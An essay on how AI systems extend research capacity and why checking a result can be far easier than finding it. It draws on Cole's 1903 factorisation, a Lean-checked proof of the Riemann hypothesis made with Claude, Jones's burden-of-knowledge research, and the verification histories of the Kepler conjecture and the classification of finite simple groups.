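# How AI systems could extend the limits of human research and of checking it

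## The gap between finding a result and checking it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, which no human has read in full. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checking software, declared their "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

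Anyone who wants to build on this theorem has to decide how much to rely on such confidence. *Research capacity* is the range of problems that a person, team or field can solve with the time, memory and training it has. *Checking* a result, or *verification*, means establishing that it is correct without rediscovering it. AI systems have begun to extend research capacity beyond what people can read, so it now matters a great deal how much less work it takes to check a result than to find it. For some results the difference is very large, and an example from 1903 shows why.

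### Cole's factorisation

On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society on factoring large numbers. As Corry (2015), in *From number theory to e-commerce*, tells the story, Cole went to the board, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by repeated doubling, and then multiplied two other numbers by longhand:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

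The two results agreed, the audience applauded, and Cole sat down without having spoken. According to ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016), the lecture lasted almost an hour. When someone asked Cole in 1911 how long finding the factors had taken, he reportedly answered "three years of Sundays", which would be about 150 days of work.

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes the search. Any factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608, so most candidates drop out at once. With this and similar restrictions he sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found nothing. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and such a pair gives factors as long as a − b is more than 1. By working out which remainders a could leave on division by 5, 7, 8, 13 and a few other numbers he narrowed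 the field, and one combination of cases left only values of the form

a = 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384

More sifting left x = 287, which gives a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783. The two factors are a − b and a + b.

Someone who only wants to check the answer can ignore all of this. They just need to multiply a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and many additions. The claim is exact, so they don't have to judge whether the product is close enough to 2⁶⁷ − 1. They need only the two factors, not Cole's worksheets. They don't have to trust Cole either. His first round of sifting relied on a "presumption" about certain remainders that he had not proved, but the factors would be equally good evidence even if he had guessed them.

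The multiplication shows that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Proving that the two factors are themselves prime takes a further argument.

An earlier result about the same number came without such evidence. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had a method for testing whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and ProofWiki's *Factors of Mersenne Number M67* dates his demonstration that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite to 1876. Cole cites a book in which Lucas announced that his calculations indicated that 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite. He was right about the first, but 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime. The book gave readers only his conclusions, so they could have found the error only by redoing the calculations.

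Cole's factors are an example of a *certificate*: extra information that comes with an answer and makes the answer quick to check. The advantage of a certificate can grow with the size of the problem. Corry describes how a team led by Samuel Wagstaff at Purdue University split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits in 1997. This took about 100,000 computer hours, or more than eleven years on a single machine. Checking the result by multiplying the two factors by hand takes 6,960 single-digit products, about 64 times as many as Cole needed. That would take a person about a week and a computer almost no time.

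### Proofs as certificates

Unlike a factorisation, which concerns one number, the Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many points, so no single multiplication could confirm it. The certificate for a general statement like this is a proof, and how quickly anyone can check a proof depends on how it is written.

An *ordinary-language proof* is one that a mathematician writes for human readers, in words and symbols, leaving out the routine steps. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* describes the typical omission as the line that everyone in the room already knows to be true. Omitting these steps keeps proofs short, but readers must be able to fill them in. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took months of work to verify.

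A *formal proof* is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. On paper, one line is enough to show that the square of an odd number is odd: (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. A formal version has to define "odd", name 2k² + 2k as the number that makes the square fit the definition, and justify the algebra from rules already in the system. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write such proofs and have them checked. Alpöge used Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each step. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

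Formal proofs are long because they spell out every step. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that the proof has 13 million lines of Lean, with 30,300 intermediate theorems. Wiles's proof is 129 pages, presumably in part because he could cite earlier work that the agents had to prove. The Riemann proof is longer, at 17 million lines. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to read it.

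A program can check the same text quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks to find the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. Compiling the code took more time, but finding the proof still took far longer than checking it, as in Cole's case.

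A proof checker can independently check Claude's results, even though both are software, because the two work in very different ways. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that an AI model is statistical and can make mistakes, whereas a proof checker applies fixed logical rules to the letter. People therefore have to trust the checker but not Claude, just as Cole's audience didn't have to trust Cole.

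The checker must be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false result. The Lean and Mathlib communities cite a formal proof of soundness for con-leche and con-ron, two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof. The soundness proof assumes standard set theory, so trusting the programs still requires trusting a foundation that mathematicians already rely on.

If a sound checker accepts a proof, that settles the matter, but even a good checker can fail to accept a correct proof. A program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Sutherland found that older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the Riemann proof because it contains a construction that they do not support. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them once he raised the limit. None of this counted against the proof, since a failure to accept may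 only mean that someone has to try again.

### Correct, asked for, understood

People who ask whether a proof like Alpöge's "holds up" tend to combine three questions that are better asked separately: whether the result is correct, whether it is the result someone asked for, and whether anyone understands it.

A proof checker's kernel checks only whether the steps form a valid chain, so a badly written proof can still pass. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge describing his own code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

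A result may pass a check without answering the question that was asked. If Cole had written 1 × 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 on the board, the product would have been correct but useless, because the question was about factors greater than 1. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, raised the same concern about the Riemann proof. He was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, and he added that one must make sure a Lean verification is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

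The definition of the Riemann hypothesis used in Lean, which Sutherland prints, is two lines long and gives an idea of what can go wrong. Setting aside the point 1, it states that every point of the complex plane where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for the negative even integers. The statement would be false without that exception, since the function is zero at all of those integers, and too many exceptions would make it true but nearly empty. The kernel cannot check that the definition matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody has to read it and compare. Anyone can read two lines, which is a large part of why a 17-million-line proof can be usable. Names need the same care, because Alpöge also claimed the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", and Sutherland notes that the label here covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

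Accepting the result is also different from understanding it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London accepted it but said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge conceded much the same. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he presented "a complete argument" before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Attempts to understand the proof began at once. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI systems, which reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. By about 1 December there were two fuller accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI had written much of both, and no independent human reviewer had gone through either in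 full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

The reverse also happened on 20 November, when Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. He presumably knows why each step is there, but it is still an open question whether the proof is correct. Although his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, Masullo himself said the paper was in no state for submission, and no checker has passed it.

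Which questions matter depends on what someone wants the result for. An engineer or mathematician who only needs to know that the theorem is true can stop at the first two. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires more. According to Business Standard, the proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, undergo at least two years of scrutiny and be generally accepted by mathematicians. General acceptance probably depends on all three questions, and it may come slowly for a proof that its own author cannot fully explain.

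### Where checking is no easier

There is no general law that checking must be easier than finding. With factorisation, the gap depends on the best known method, and nobody has proved that no fast method exists. MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes that a computer today finds Cole's factors in a few seconds. Formal proofs have a firmer guarantee, but only for checking. As the essay *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains, checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that comes to an end, while for any reasonably rich system of mathematics no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. The guarantee does not limit how long the proof will be or ensure that anyone will manage to write it in a form that a program can read.

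Some claims are as hard to check as they were to find. In a footnote to his paper, Cole called Seelhoff's published proof that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory". Seelhoff had left nothing that could be tested quickly, so Cole did the computation himself. Cole had also searched the first sixteen million numbers for a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 and found none. In the summer of 1903, a sceptic would have had to sift them all again to confirm this. By November, Cole's two factors had made the same claim much easier to check, because anyone who could show that both are prime would know that there are no smaller ones. Much of experimental science has no equivalent of Cole's factors, and the surest way to confirm a measured effect is often to repeat the experiment, which can take about as much work as the original.

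Other claims have no agreed check at all. In the report that Off the Kuff reproduces, Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Whether Conrad is right depends on what mathematicians owe one another, and they have no procedure for settling that question that he and Alpöge would both have to accept. The same is true of many claims in philosophy, policy and long-range strategy, including some that people would most like AI systems to help with.

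## What training time, age and memory do to the problems people can solve

Cole's search took three years of Sundays. A harder problem could have taken his whole career. An even harder one might have required more mathematics than he could learn and then apply in his lifetime, and he would have failed to solve it even if the answer were easy to check.

In *The limits of science*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1950) asked whether science as a whole could come to an end, even under the best conditions and without any accident befalling it. Another essay from his collected works, *The Problems, Future and Limits of Science* (1995), names two obstacles. One is that society might lose interest in science and young people might come to dislike the idea of giving their lives to it. The other is that the human mind's finite capacity may be too small for the problems that eventually arise in science.

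Human capacity can be limited in several ways, and the remedies differ. If a problem takes more years than one person has, a team can divide the work. If people can't hold enough in mind at once, they can write things down. But if no human mind can grasp the answer to a question, neither remedy will help.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2008), models how a limited lifetime constrains research. The model starts from the fact that the owner of a machine can sell it to someone else, but each new researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, and people absorb information at a limited rate. The *burden of knowledge* is the growing amount that a newcomer must learn before reaching the frontier of a field.

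A newcomer with more to learn can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or can learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones uses the microprocessor to show how narrow experts depend on one another. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and was probably the only person in the world who did.

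In the model, the knowledge behind each area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, forms a circle. The *depth* D is the total amount of knowledge around the circle, and an innovator chooses a *breadth* b, the share of the circle to learn. Learning that share costs (bD)^ε, where ε determines how steeply the cost rises with the amount learnt. People with more breadth have more ideas. But carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so an innovator who covers half of it needs one partner. In general, the team size is 1/b, rounded up to a whole number.

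People in the model also choose their field. They prefer fields that are easy to learn or rich in opportunities but avoid crowded ones, which evens out lifetime incomes across fields. Innovators spend a fixed fraction of lifetime income on education, so they get the same amount of education in every field. In a deeper field, that education covers a narrower range of knowledge, so people specialise more and work in larger teams.

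By the same reasoning, innovators can know more than their predecessors did but be less able to work alone. As the economy grows, people spend more on education, but depth also grows. Suppose education spending doubles and cost is proportional to the amount learnt (ε = 1), so each innovator learns twice as much. If depth triples over the same period, someone who would once have covered half the circle now covers a third, and a project that needed two people needs three.

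Jones derives a formula for long-run growth from these assumptions. If n is the growth rate of the population, productivity grows at the rate

g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Here σ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work, β how much breadth helps them have ideas, and δ how fast depth increases as productivity rises. The term χ is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, and negative if earlier researchers have already taken the easy ones. The term β(δ − 1/ε) represents the burden of knowledge. It is positive, and lowers growth, when specialists become narrower over time. Growth then stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

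A positive burden affects the formula in much the same way as a negative χ, so growth figures alone cannot show whether ideas are running out or people just need longer to reach them. For this reason, Jones also looked at how inventors behave.

### Evidence from patents

Jones used 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in each of 36 technological categories. To measure specialisation, he counted how often inventors switched fields between one patent and the next. He looked only at people who patented alone, because you can't tell from a team's patent who was expert in what. The probability of a switch fell by about 6% per decade. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

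Jones then compared fields. A patent cites earlier patents, which cite others in turn, and he used the size of this whole tree to measure depth. Inventors in deeper areas worked in larger teams and switched fields less. Drug patents, for example, averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But in 31 of the 36 categories, people made their first invention at an average age of 29, and a tree one standard deviation larger went with a delay of at most a tenth of a year.

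This result is surprising, because one would expect people in harder fields to start later. Jones's model explains it, but that supports the model less than a successful forecast would, because he designed the model to fit facts he already had.

The data on age are also the weakest part of the study. Patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones looked inventors up on a website, AnyBirthday.com, and found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 who had listed a postcode. The matched inventors are only 7.5% of American inventors and are not a random sample, because postcodes appear only on patents whose inventors had not yet signed over the rights. The results on teams and specialisation don't depend on these matches.

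Jones concedes that each trend could have another cause. Longer schooling might reflect demand for credentials, for instance, and larger teams might reflect how funders award money. But his argument rests on the trends taken together. If the distance to the frontier had stayed the same, people who studied longer should have ended up with broader knowledge, but their knowledge seems to have become narrower.

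Teams don't solve the problem in Jones's model, even though he assumes they cost nothing to form or run, because people with narrower expertise still have fewer ideas of their own. Better teaching is a more plausible solution. Jones accepts that faster ways of passing on knowledge could outweigh the growth in what there is to learn, although he expects physiology to limit how fast anyone can learn. He adds that a scientific revolution could simplify a field, and that new opportunities could make researchers so productive that the burden of knowledge no longer holds back growth.

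### Careers that start later

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) studied how longer training affects careers, using data on 547 winners of Nobel Prizes in the sciences and economics and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. The average age at which these people did their great work rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after he controlled for field and country of birth.

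Part of this rise comes from the ageing of the population. When more people are older, more discoveries will come from older people even if nobody's abilities change. Jones used census data for the American innovators to separate this effect from changes in working lives. He attributed about five of the eight years to working lives and three to the ageing population.

The main change in innovators' careers was a later start. He estimated that the average innovator became active in research at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, and that the most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. He found no sign that people made up for starting later by doing more great work after middle age.

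Someone who begins independent research at 31 instead of 23 and stops at 60 has 29 productive years instead of 37, a loss of 22%. If they continue until 70, the loss is 17%. Jones estimates a larger fall in lifetime potential, 30%, because he weights each year by how likely it is to produce great work, and the lost years came just before the old peak at age 30.

Longer training seems to explain much of the delay. The age at which Nobel laureates finished their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. The two world wars are close to an experiment, because they interrupted the education of people who happened to be between their first degree and their doctorate in 1914 or 1939. Both groups finished about two years late, which is good evidence that people can't skip training. The evidence that a delay in training also delays discovery is weaker. Great achievements came two to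 three years later for the Second World War group, but Jones found little such effect for the First World War group.

The trend can reverse, as it did in physics in the early twentieth century. Physicists began to take their doctorates and make their discoveries at younger ages, which reached a low in the late 1920s before rising again. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), by Jones and the economist Bruce Weinberg, connects this to quantum mechanics. The existing theory had failed, so a young physicist could reach the frontier without mastering all of it. Other fields, which had no comparable revolution, show no similar dip in age.

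### Age and the quality of work

A late start matters because people seldom do their best work late in life. Of the great achievements Jones studied, 42% came in people's thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after fifty. The physicist Paul Dirac thought the best work came early, and wrote a verse in which a physicist past thirty is better off dead. He did his own major work at 26, but only 7% of the achievements came at or before that age.

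Psychologists distinguish *fluid* ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* ability, their accumulated knowledge and skill. Fluid ability tends to decline over adult life, while accumulated knowledge remains stable or keeps growing well into middle age. Researchers disagree about when the decline starts. Timothy Salthouse, who mostly compared people of different ages, placed it in early adulthood, whereas K. Warner Schaie, who followed the same people for decades, placed it much later. Both methods have a bias. Comparing age groups mixes up the effects of ageing with those of changes in schooling, and people who take the same tests repeatedly get better at them.

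Research draws on both abilities, which may be why great scientific output typically peaks in middle age, as Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014) report in *Age and scientific genius*. They also stress that some people make pioneering contributions much earlier or later than others.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) that a scientist's most-cited paper is about equally likely to be any paper in their career, from the first to the last. This seems to contradict the idea that scientists decline with age, and it is a good reason not to write off older researchers. But if every paper has the same chance of being exceptional, starting late is still a disadvantage, because a shorter career produces fewer papers. At three papers a year, a 37-year career produces 111 papers and a 29-year career produces 87.

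The kind of work people do may also change with age. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by researchers at the universities of Pittsburgh and Chicago, which covered more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020. As scientists aged, they tended to become better at connecting existing ideas in new ways and less likely to produce disruptive work. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it drew on, which suggests it has replaced that work. The researchers think scientists become attached to the ideas they built their careers on.

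It isn't clear that this is a decline. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that papers combining distant ideas tended to be less disruptive, whatever the field, period or team size. They argue that combining topics usually extends the dominant ideas, while disruption replaces an idea within its own topic. An older scientist who makes more connections and overturns fewer ideas may therefore have moved to a different kind of research rather than become a worse researcher.

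Habits may matter as well as age. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) found that papers and patents tended to be more disruptive when their authors drew on a wider range of earlier work and cited less of their own. A sixty-year-old researcher could do both. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) questions whether the disruption index used in such studies captures paradigm-shifting creativity, and retests the finding about ageing scientists with other indices on 23 million papers. I would put more weight on the late start of careers, which Jones measured without any such index.

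### How much one mind can hold

Even a well-trained researcher in mid-career can think about only a few things at once. In his 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that people can hold about four separate items in mind when they can't rehearse or group them.

But an item can be large. Psychologists call several pieces of information remembered as one item a *chunk*. To someone who has studied number theory, "the zeta function" is one chunk. A beginner has to keep track of an infinite sum, the numbers for which the sum makes sense, and how mathematicians extend the function to other numbers, which leaves little room in memory to think about where the function is zero. Training makes chunks larger, so people can keep more in mind at once, but it takes years out of their working lives.

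Writing helps too. Cole could not have kept all his remainders in his head, but he could write them down and work through them a few at a time. Writing probably helps less when the difficulty is seeing how distant parts of an argument fit together, because the reader still has to recall those parts.

Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, writes that many articles in pure mathematics now depend on long chains of earlier results that no single person can fully absorb. The mathematicians who write them trust results they have not worked through themselves. Mathematicians can therefore know more as a group than any one of them does, as long as the results they share are correct.

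### Falling research productivity

If researchers start later and know a narrower part of their field, a country should need more of them to make the same progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing growth rates by the research effort behind them. They report that research productivity is falling sharply wherever they look, and that it halves every 13 years for the United States as a whole (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). The country would have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

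Benjamin Jones calculates in *Age and Great Invention* that a typical research worker now contributes about 30% as much to productivity gains as one did at the start of the twentieth century. This is a much smaller decline than halving every 13 years, which would leave about 0.5% after a century.

Part of this gap probably comes from what each calculation counts as output. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, so a researcher who adds the same absolute amount every year appears less productive as the economy grows. This measure is right if a new idea should multiply what already exists, but it exaggerates the decline if ideas only add to it.

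Slow growth may also have causes outside research. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that ideas may face growing barriers before they become products and buildings, or that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. Both explanations are plausible, and the growth figures can't rule them out. But they don't explain as well why solo inventors have become less likely to change fields, although institutions that reward narrow specialists could have contributed.

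Jones thinks shorter careers account for nearly half of the fall in output per researcher, since lifetime potential dropped by 30% and output by 70%. That comparison overstates the effect of shorter careers if it multiplies with the effects of other causes. A 30% loss would then leave output at 70% of its old level, and other causes must have cut it from 70% to 30%, which is a larger proportional fall. The late start to careers matters on either calculation, but most of the decline still needs another explanation.

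### Questions that may be closed to us

Longer lives, larger teams and better notes would help only if people could understand the answer once they had enough time. Wigner had doubts about this. In remarks in Fizikai Szemle, a Hungarian physics journal, he points out that a dog can learn several things but nobody can teach it the multiplication table. Humans are in a sense animals too, so our intellect may also have strong limits.

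The philosopher Colin McGinn calls such a limit *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory, and McGinn has argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which lie beyond their abilities. In an essay on chomsky.info, he discusses Descartes's observation that people use language in endlessly new ways that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them, and he thinks this has consequences for what humans can understand.

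The physicist David Deutsch disagrees. "I think nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery," he is quoted as saying in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people can in principle create any explanation, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. On this view, a dog can't explain anything at all, so we can't infer our own limits from its failure at multiplication. The physicist Martin Rees has challenged Deutsch's optimism.

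The main question is whether human thought is universal in this sense, and it is hard to think of evidence that would settle it. People working on a problem can't tell whether it is closed to them or they just haven't solved it yet. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved from 1859 to 2026, but that alone was never a reason to think it was closed.

Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand anything given enough time, they may not have enough time. Reading the Riemann proof in Lean would take about 24 years, which is most of a career that runs from age 31 to 60.

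### Which limits AI systems share

A trained AI model doesn't age, and its owner can copy it in far less time than it took to train. An AI company can therefore train a model once and run many copies, whereas universities have to train each mathematician from the beginning. Jones's contrast between knowledge and machines doesn't hold for AI models, because the owner can transfer what a model has learnt like any other property. One model can also cover many fields, so it may span knowledge in Jones's circle that would otherwise require a team.

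The Riemann proof is an extreme example, because Alpöge did not have to master the surrounding mathematics first, as a mathematician working alone would have. But the burden of knowledge remains for anyone who wants to understand the proof.

Yates describes a more modest case, in which people had a rough idea of how long the work would have taken without AI. Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., helped translate Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean, finishing in days what the human contributors had expected to take them months. Mathematicians had already set out the plan and the main concepts, so Gauss saved time on carrying out the details of the proof, not on deciding how to approach it.

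AI systems have limits too. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*, though this is far larger than human working memory. After training ends, what one copy works out doesn't reach the others unless someone passes it on or trains the model again. Copies of a model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand copies don't bring the variety of a thousand people with different educations.

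AI systems' mistakes are also harder to predict than people's. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that the same AI can solve a complex problem faster than human experts and also make basic errors, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. Human mathematicians lose such misconceptions early in their training, so someone who can do the hard parts of a problem can usually do the easy ones. We can't safely assume this of an AI system.

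In March 2026, Klowden and Tao also wrote that a completely autonomous AI could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures. The Riemann proof followed eight months later. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, so it doesn't strictly contradict them, but it makes their assessment a poor guide to what people can now do with AI.

### What happens to scientists who use AI

Single cases are weak evidence about ordinary research, but there are now some large studies of it. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, compared natural scientists whose papers use AI methods with those whose papers do not. The AI users published more, received more citations and became project leaders earlier. But their work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics, and they engaged less with one another's results. The researchers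 suggest that AI draws people towards areas that already have plenty of data.

If the effect on careers is causal, AI is reversing a little of the delay Jones measured. But scientists who take up new methods early may already have been more productive or better funded. The study also covers several decades of machine learning, so its averages may not apply to the systems scientists use now.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied scientists who had begun to use language models for writing. These scientists produced considerably more papers after adopting the models. They also cited more varied earlier work, including books and papers that few others had cited. This can be compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because someone can read more widely and still work on the same topic as everyone else.

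Both studies count papers, so neither shows that scientists can now solve problems that used to be out of reach. A researcher can publish twice as many papers without solving harder problems. Li and colleagues found that combinations of existing ideas tend to be less disruptive, so if AI mainly helps people make such combinations, there is reason to expect output to rise faster than the number of breakthroughs. A better test of research capacity would compare how many problems researchers solve with and without AI, using problems that capable people had already failed to solve.

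## How much research people can check

Counting the problems that researchers solve, with or without AI, only works if someone can tell which solutions are right. Mathematicians already struggled to tell which proofs were right in the 1990s, when people still wrote all of them. Some proofs relied on more computer calculation than anyone could inspect, and one ran to hundreds of papers.

### The Kepler conjecture

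In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls take up the least room when stacked in a pyramid, the way grocers stack oranges. Balls stacked this way fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The Kepler conjecture is that no other arrangement, however irregular, fills more of it. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) outlines the argument. It begins by dividing space into cells around the balls, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its neighbours. The pattern of neighbours forms a graph, a diagram of dots joined by lines. Hales and Ferguson worked out what properties this graph would need for the arrangement to be denser than Kepler's, and a computer listed every graph that has them. They then ruled out each graph by replacing the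 exact geometric conditions with looser ones that a computer can handle easily, and showing that no arrangement of balls meets the looser conditions, so none can meet the exact ones.

The proof fails if the computer leaves a single graph off the list or rules one out by mistake, so a referee has to check the programs as well as the text. The code and data take up more than 3 gigabytes, according to MathWorld.

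The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, where most journals use between one and three. The referees held seminars that ran for full academic years. They could not inspect all the code and its output, so they looked for inconsistencies, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions behind the programs. After more than four years, they said they were 99% certain the proof was correct. According to Cambridge University Press, they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time or energy to verify the rest. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof in the future either.

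News reports in 2003 said that the *Annals* would print a warning with the paper, but the published version has none, according to MathWorld. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the referees had still not completely certified the full proof when it came out in 2006.

A partial check is weaker evidence for a proof than it sounds. Suppose a proof has 100,000 steps, and referees check 1,000 of them at random without finding a mistake. They can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the steps are wrong, but there could still be almost 300 mistakes, and one may be enough to invalidate the proof. The Kepler referees chose what to check more intelligently, but the published proof still contained a significant error in the main estimate, technically the hardest part of the text. Hales and colleagues corrected it.

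### Flyspeck

Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to prove the Kepler conjecture formally and make the referees unnecessary. The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code.

Much of that time went into improving the mathematics. As Hales revised the 1998 text for the computer, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more computation. The final version has 300 pages of text and three computer programs. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh could work on it separately because the team had stated each intermediate result precisely, so it didn't matter who proved it or how.

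The team that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The conjecture is now about as secure as any theorem in mathematics. But because the team had formalised a rewritten version of the proof, they could not say that the original, which referees spent four years checking, was free of mistakes, and nobody has certified it.

A laptop can check the main part of the formal proof in about five hours. Two of the three computer-assisted parts take less than a day each, and the third takes about 5,000 processor hours, or seven months on a single processor. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, have run all of it.

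People still have to trust some parts of a computer-checked proof. HOL Light, the proof assistant that checked most of the work, has a kernel of only a few hundred lines, which experts have examined closely. But *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) states that the project's ultimate aim is a complete proof within a single proof assistant, and the finished version falls short of that. A second assistant, Isabelle, checked the list of graphs, and HOL Light took the result as an assumption, so someone has to confirm that the statement proved in Isabelle is the one assumed in HOL Light.

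### A proof spread over 500 papers

The Kepler referees at least had the whole proof to read, but no document contained all of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

A *group* is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. *Simple* groups don't break down into smaller groups, and all finite groups are built from them, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Each belongs to one of three broad kinds or is one of 26 exceptions.

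The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is more than 10,000 pages long, in 500 papers by over 100 mathematicians, according to an Abel Prize (2008) article for general readers. At ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, reading it would take four working years. It is also unclear when the proof was finished. Daniel Gorenstein, who steered the project, said February 1981. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, says the summer of 1980, as far as he can reconstruct, and adds that at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print.

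The proof wasn't finished on either date. MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces part of a 2004 article in which Michael Aschbacher says that mathematicians had found gaps in the proof over the previous twenty years. They closed most of them quickly, but one, concerning the *quasithin* groups, was serious. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004, after mathematicians had been using the theorem for more than two decades. Their work takes up two volumes and 1,221 pages, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Book Review*.

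Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had already decided that someone should write the whole proof down in one place when they recruited Ronald Solomon in 1982. Solomon explains in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that the existing proof was spread across hundreds of journal articles, some of which cited unpublished articles. A reader who reached one of those citations had to ask somebody who remembered the argument. Gorenstein died in 1992. By 2018 seven volumes were out, Solomon had retired from his professorship, and he and his colleagues hoped to complete all twelve by 2023.

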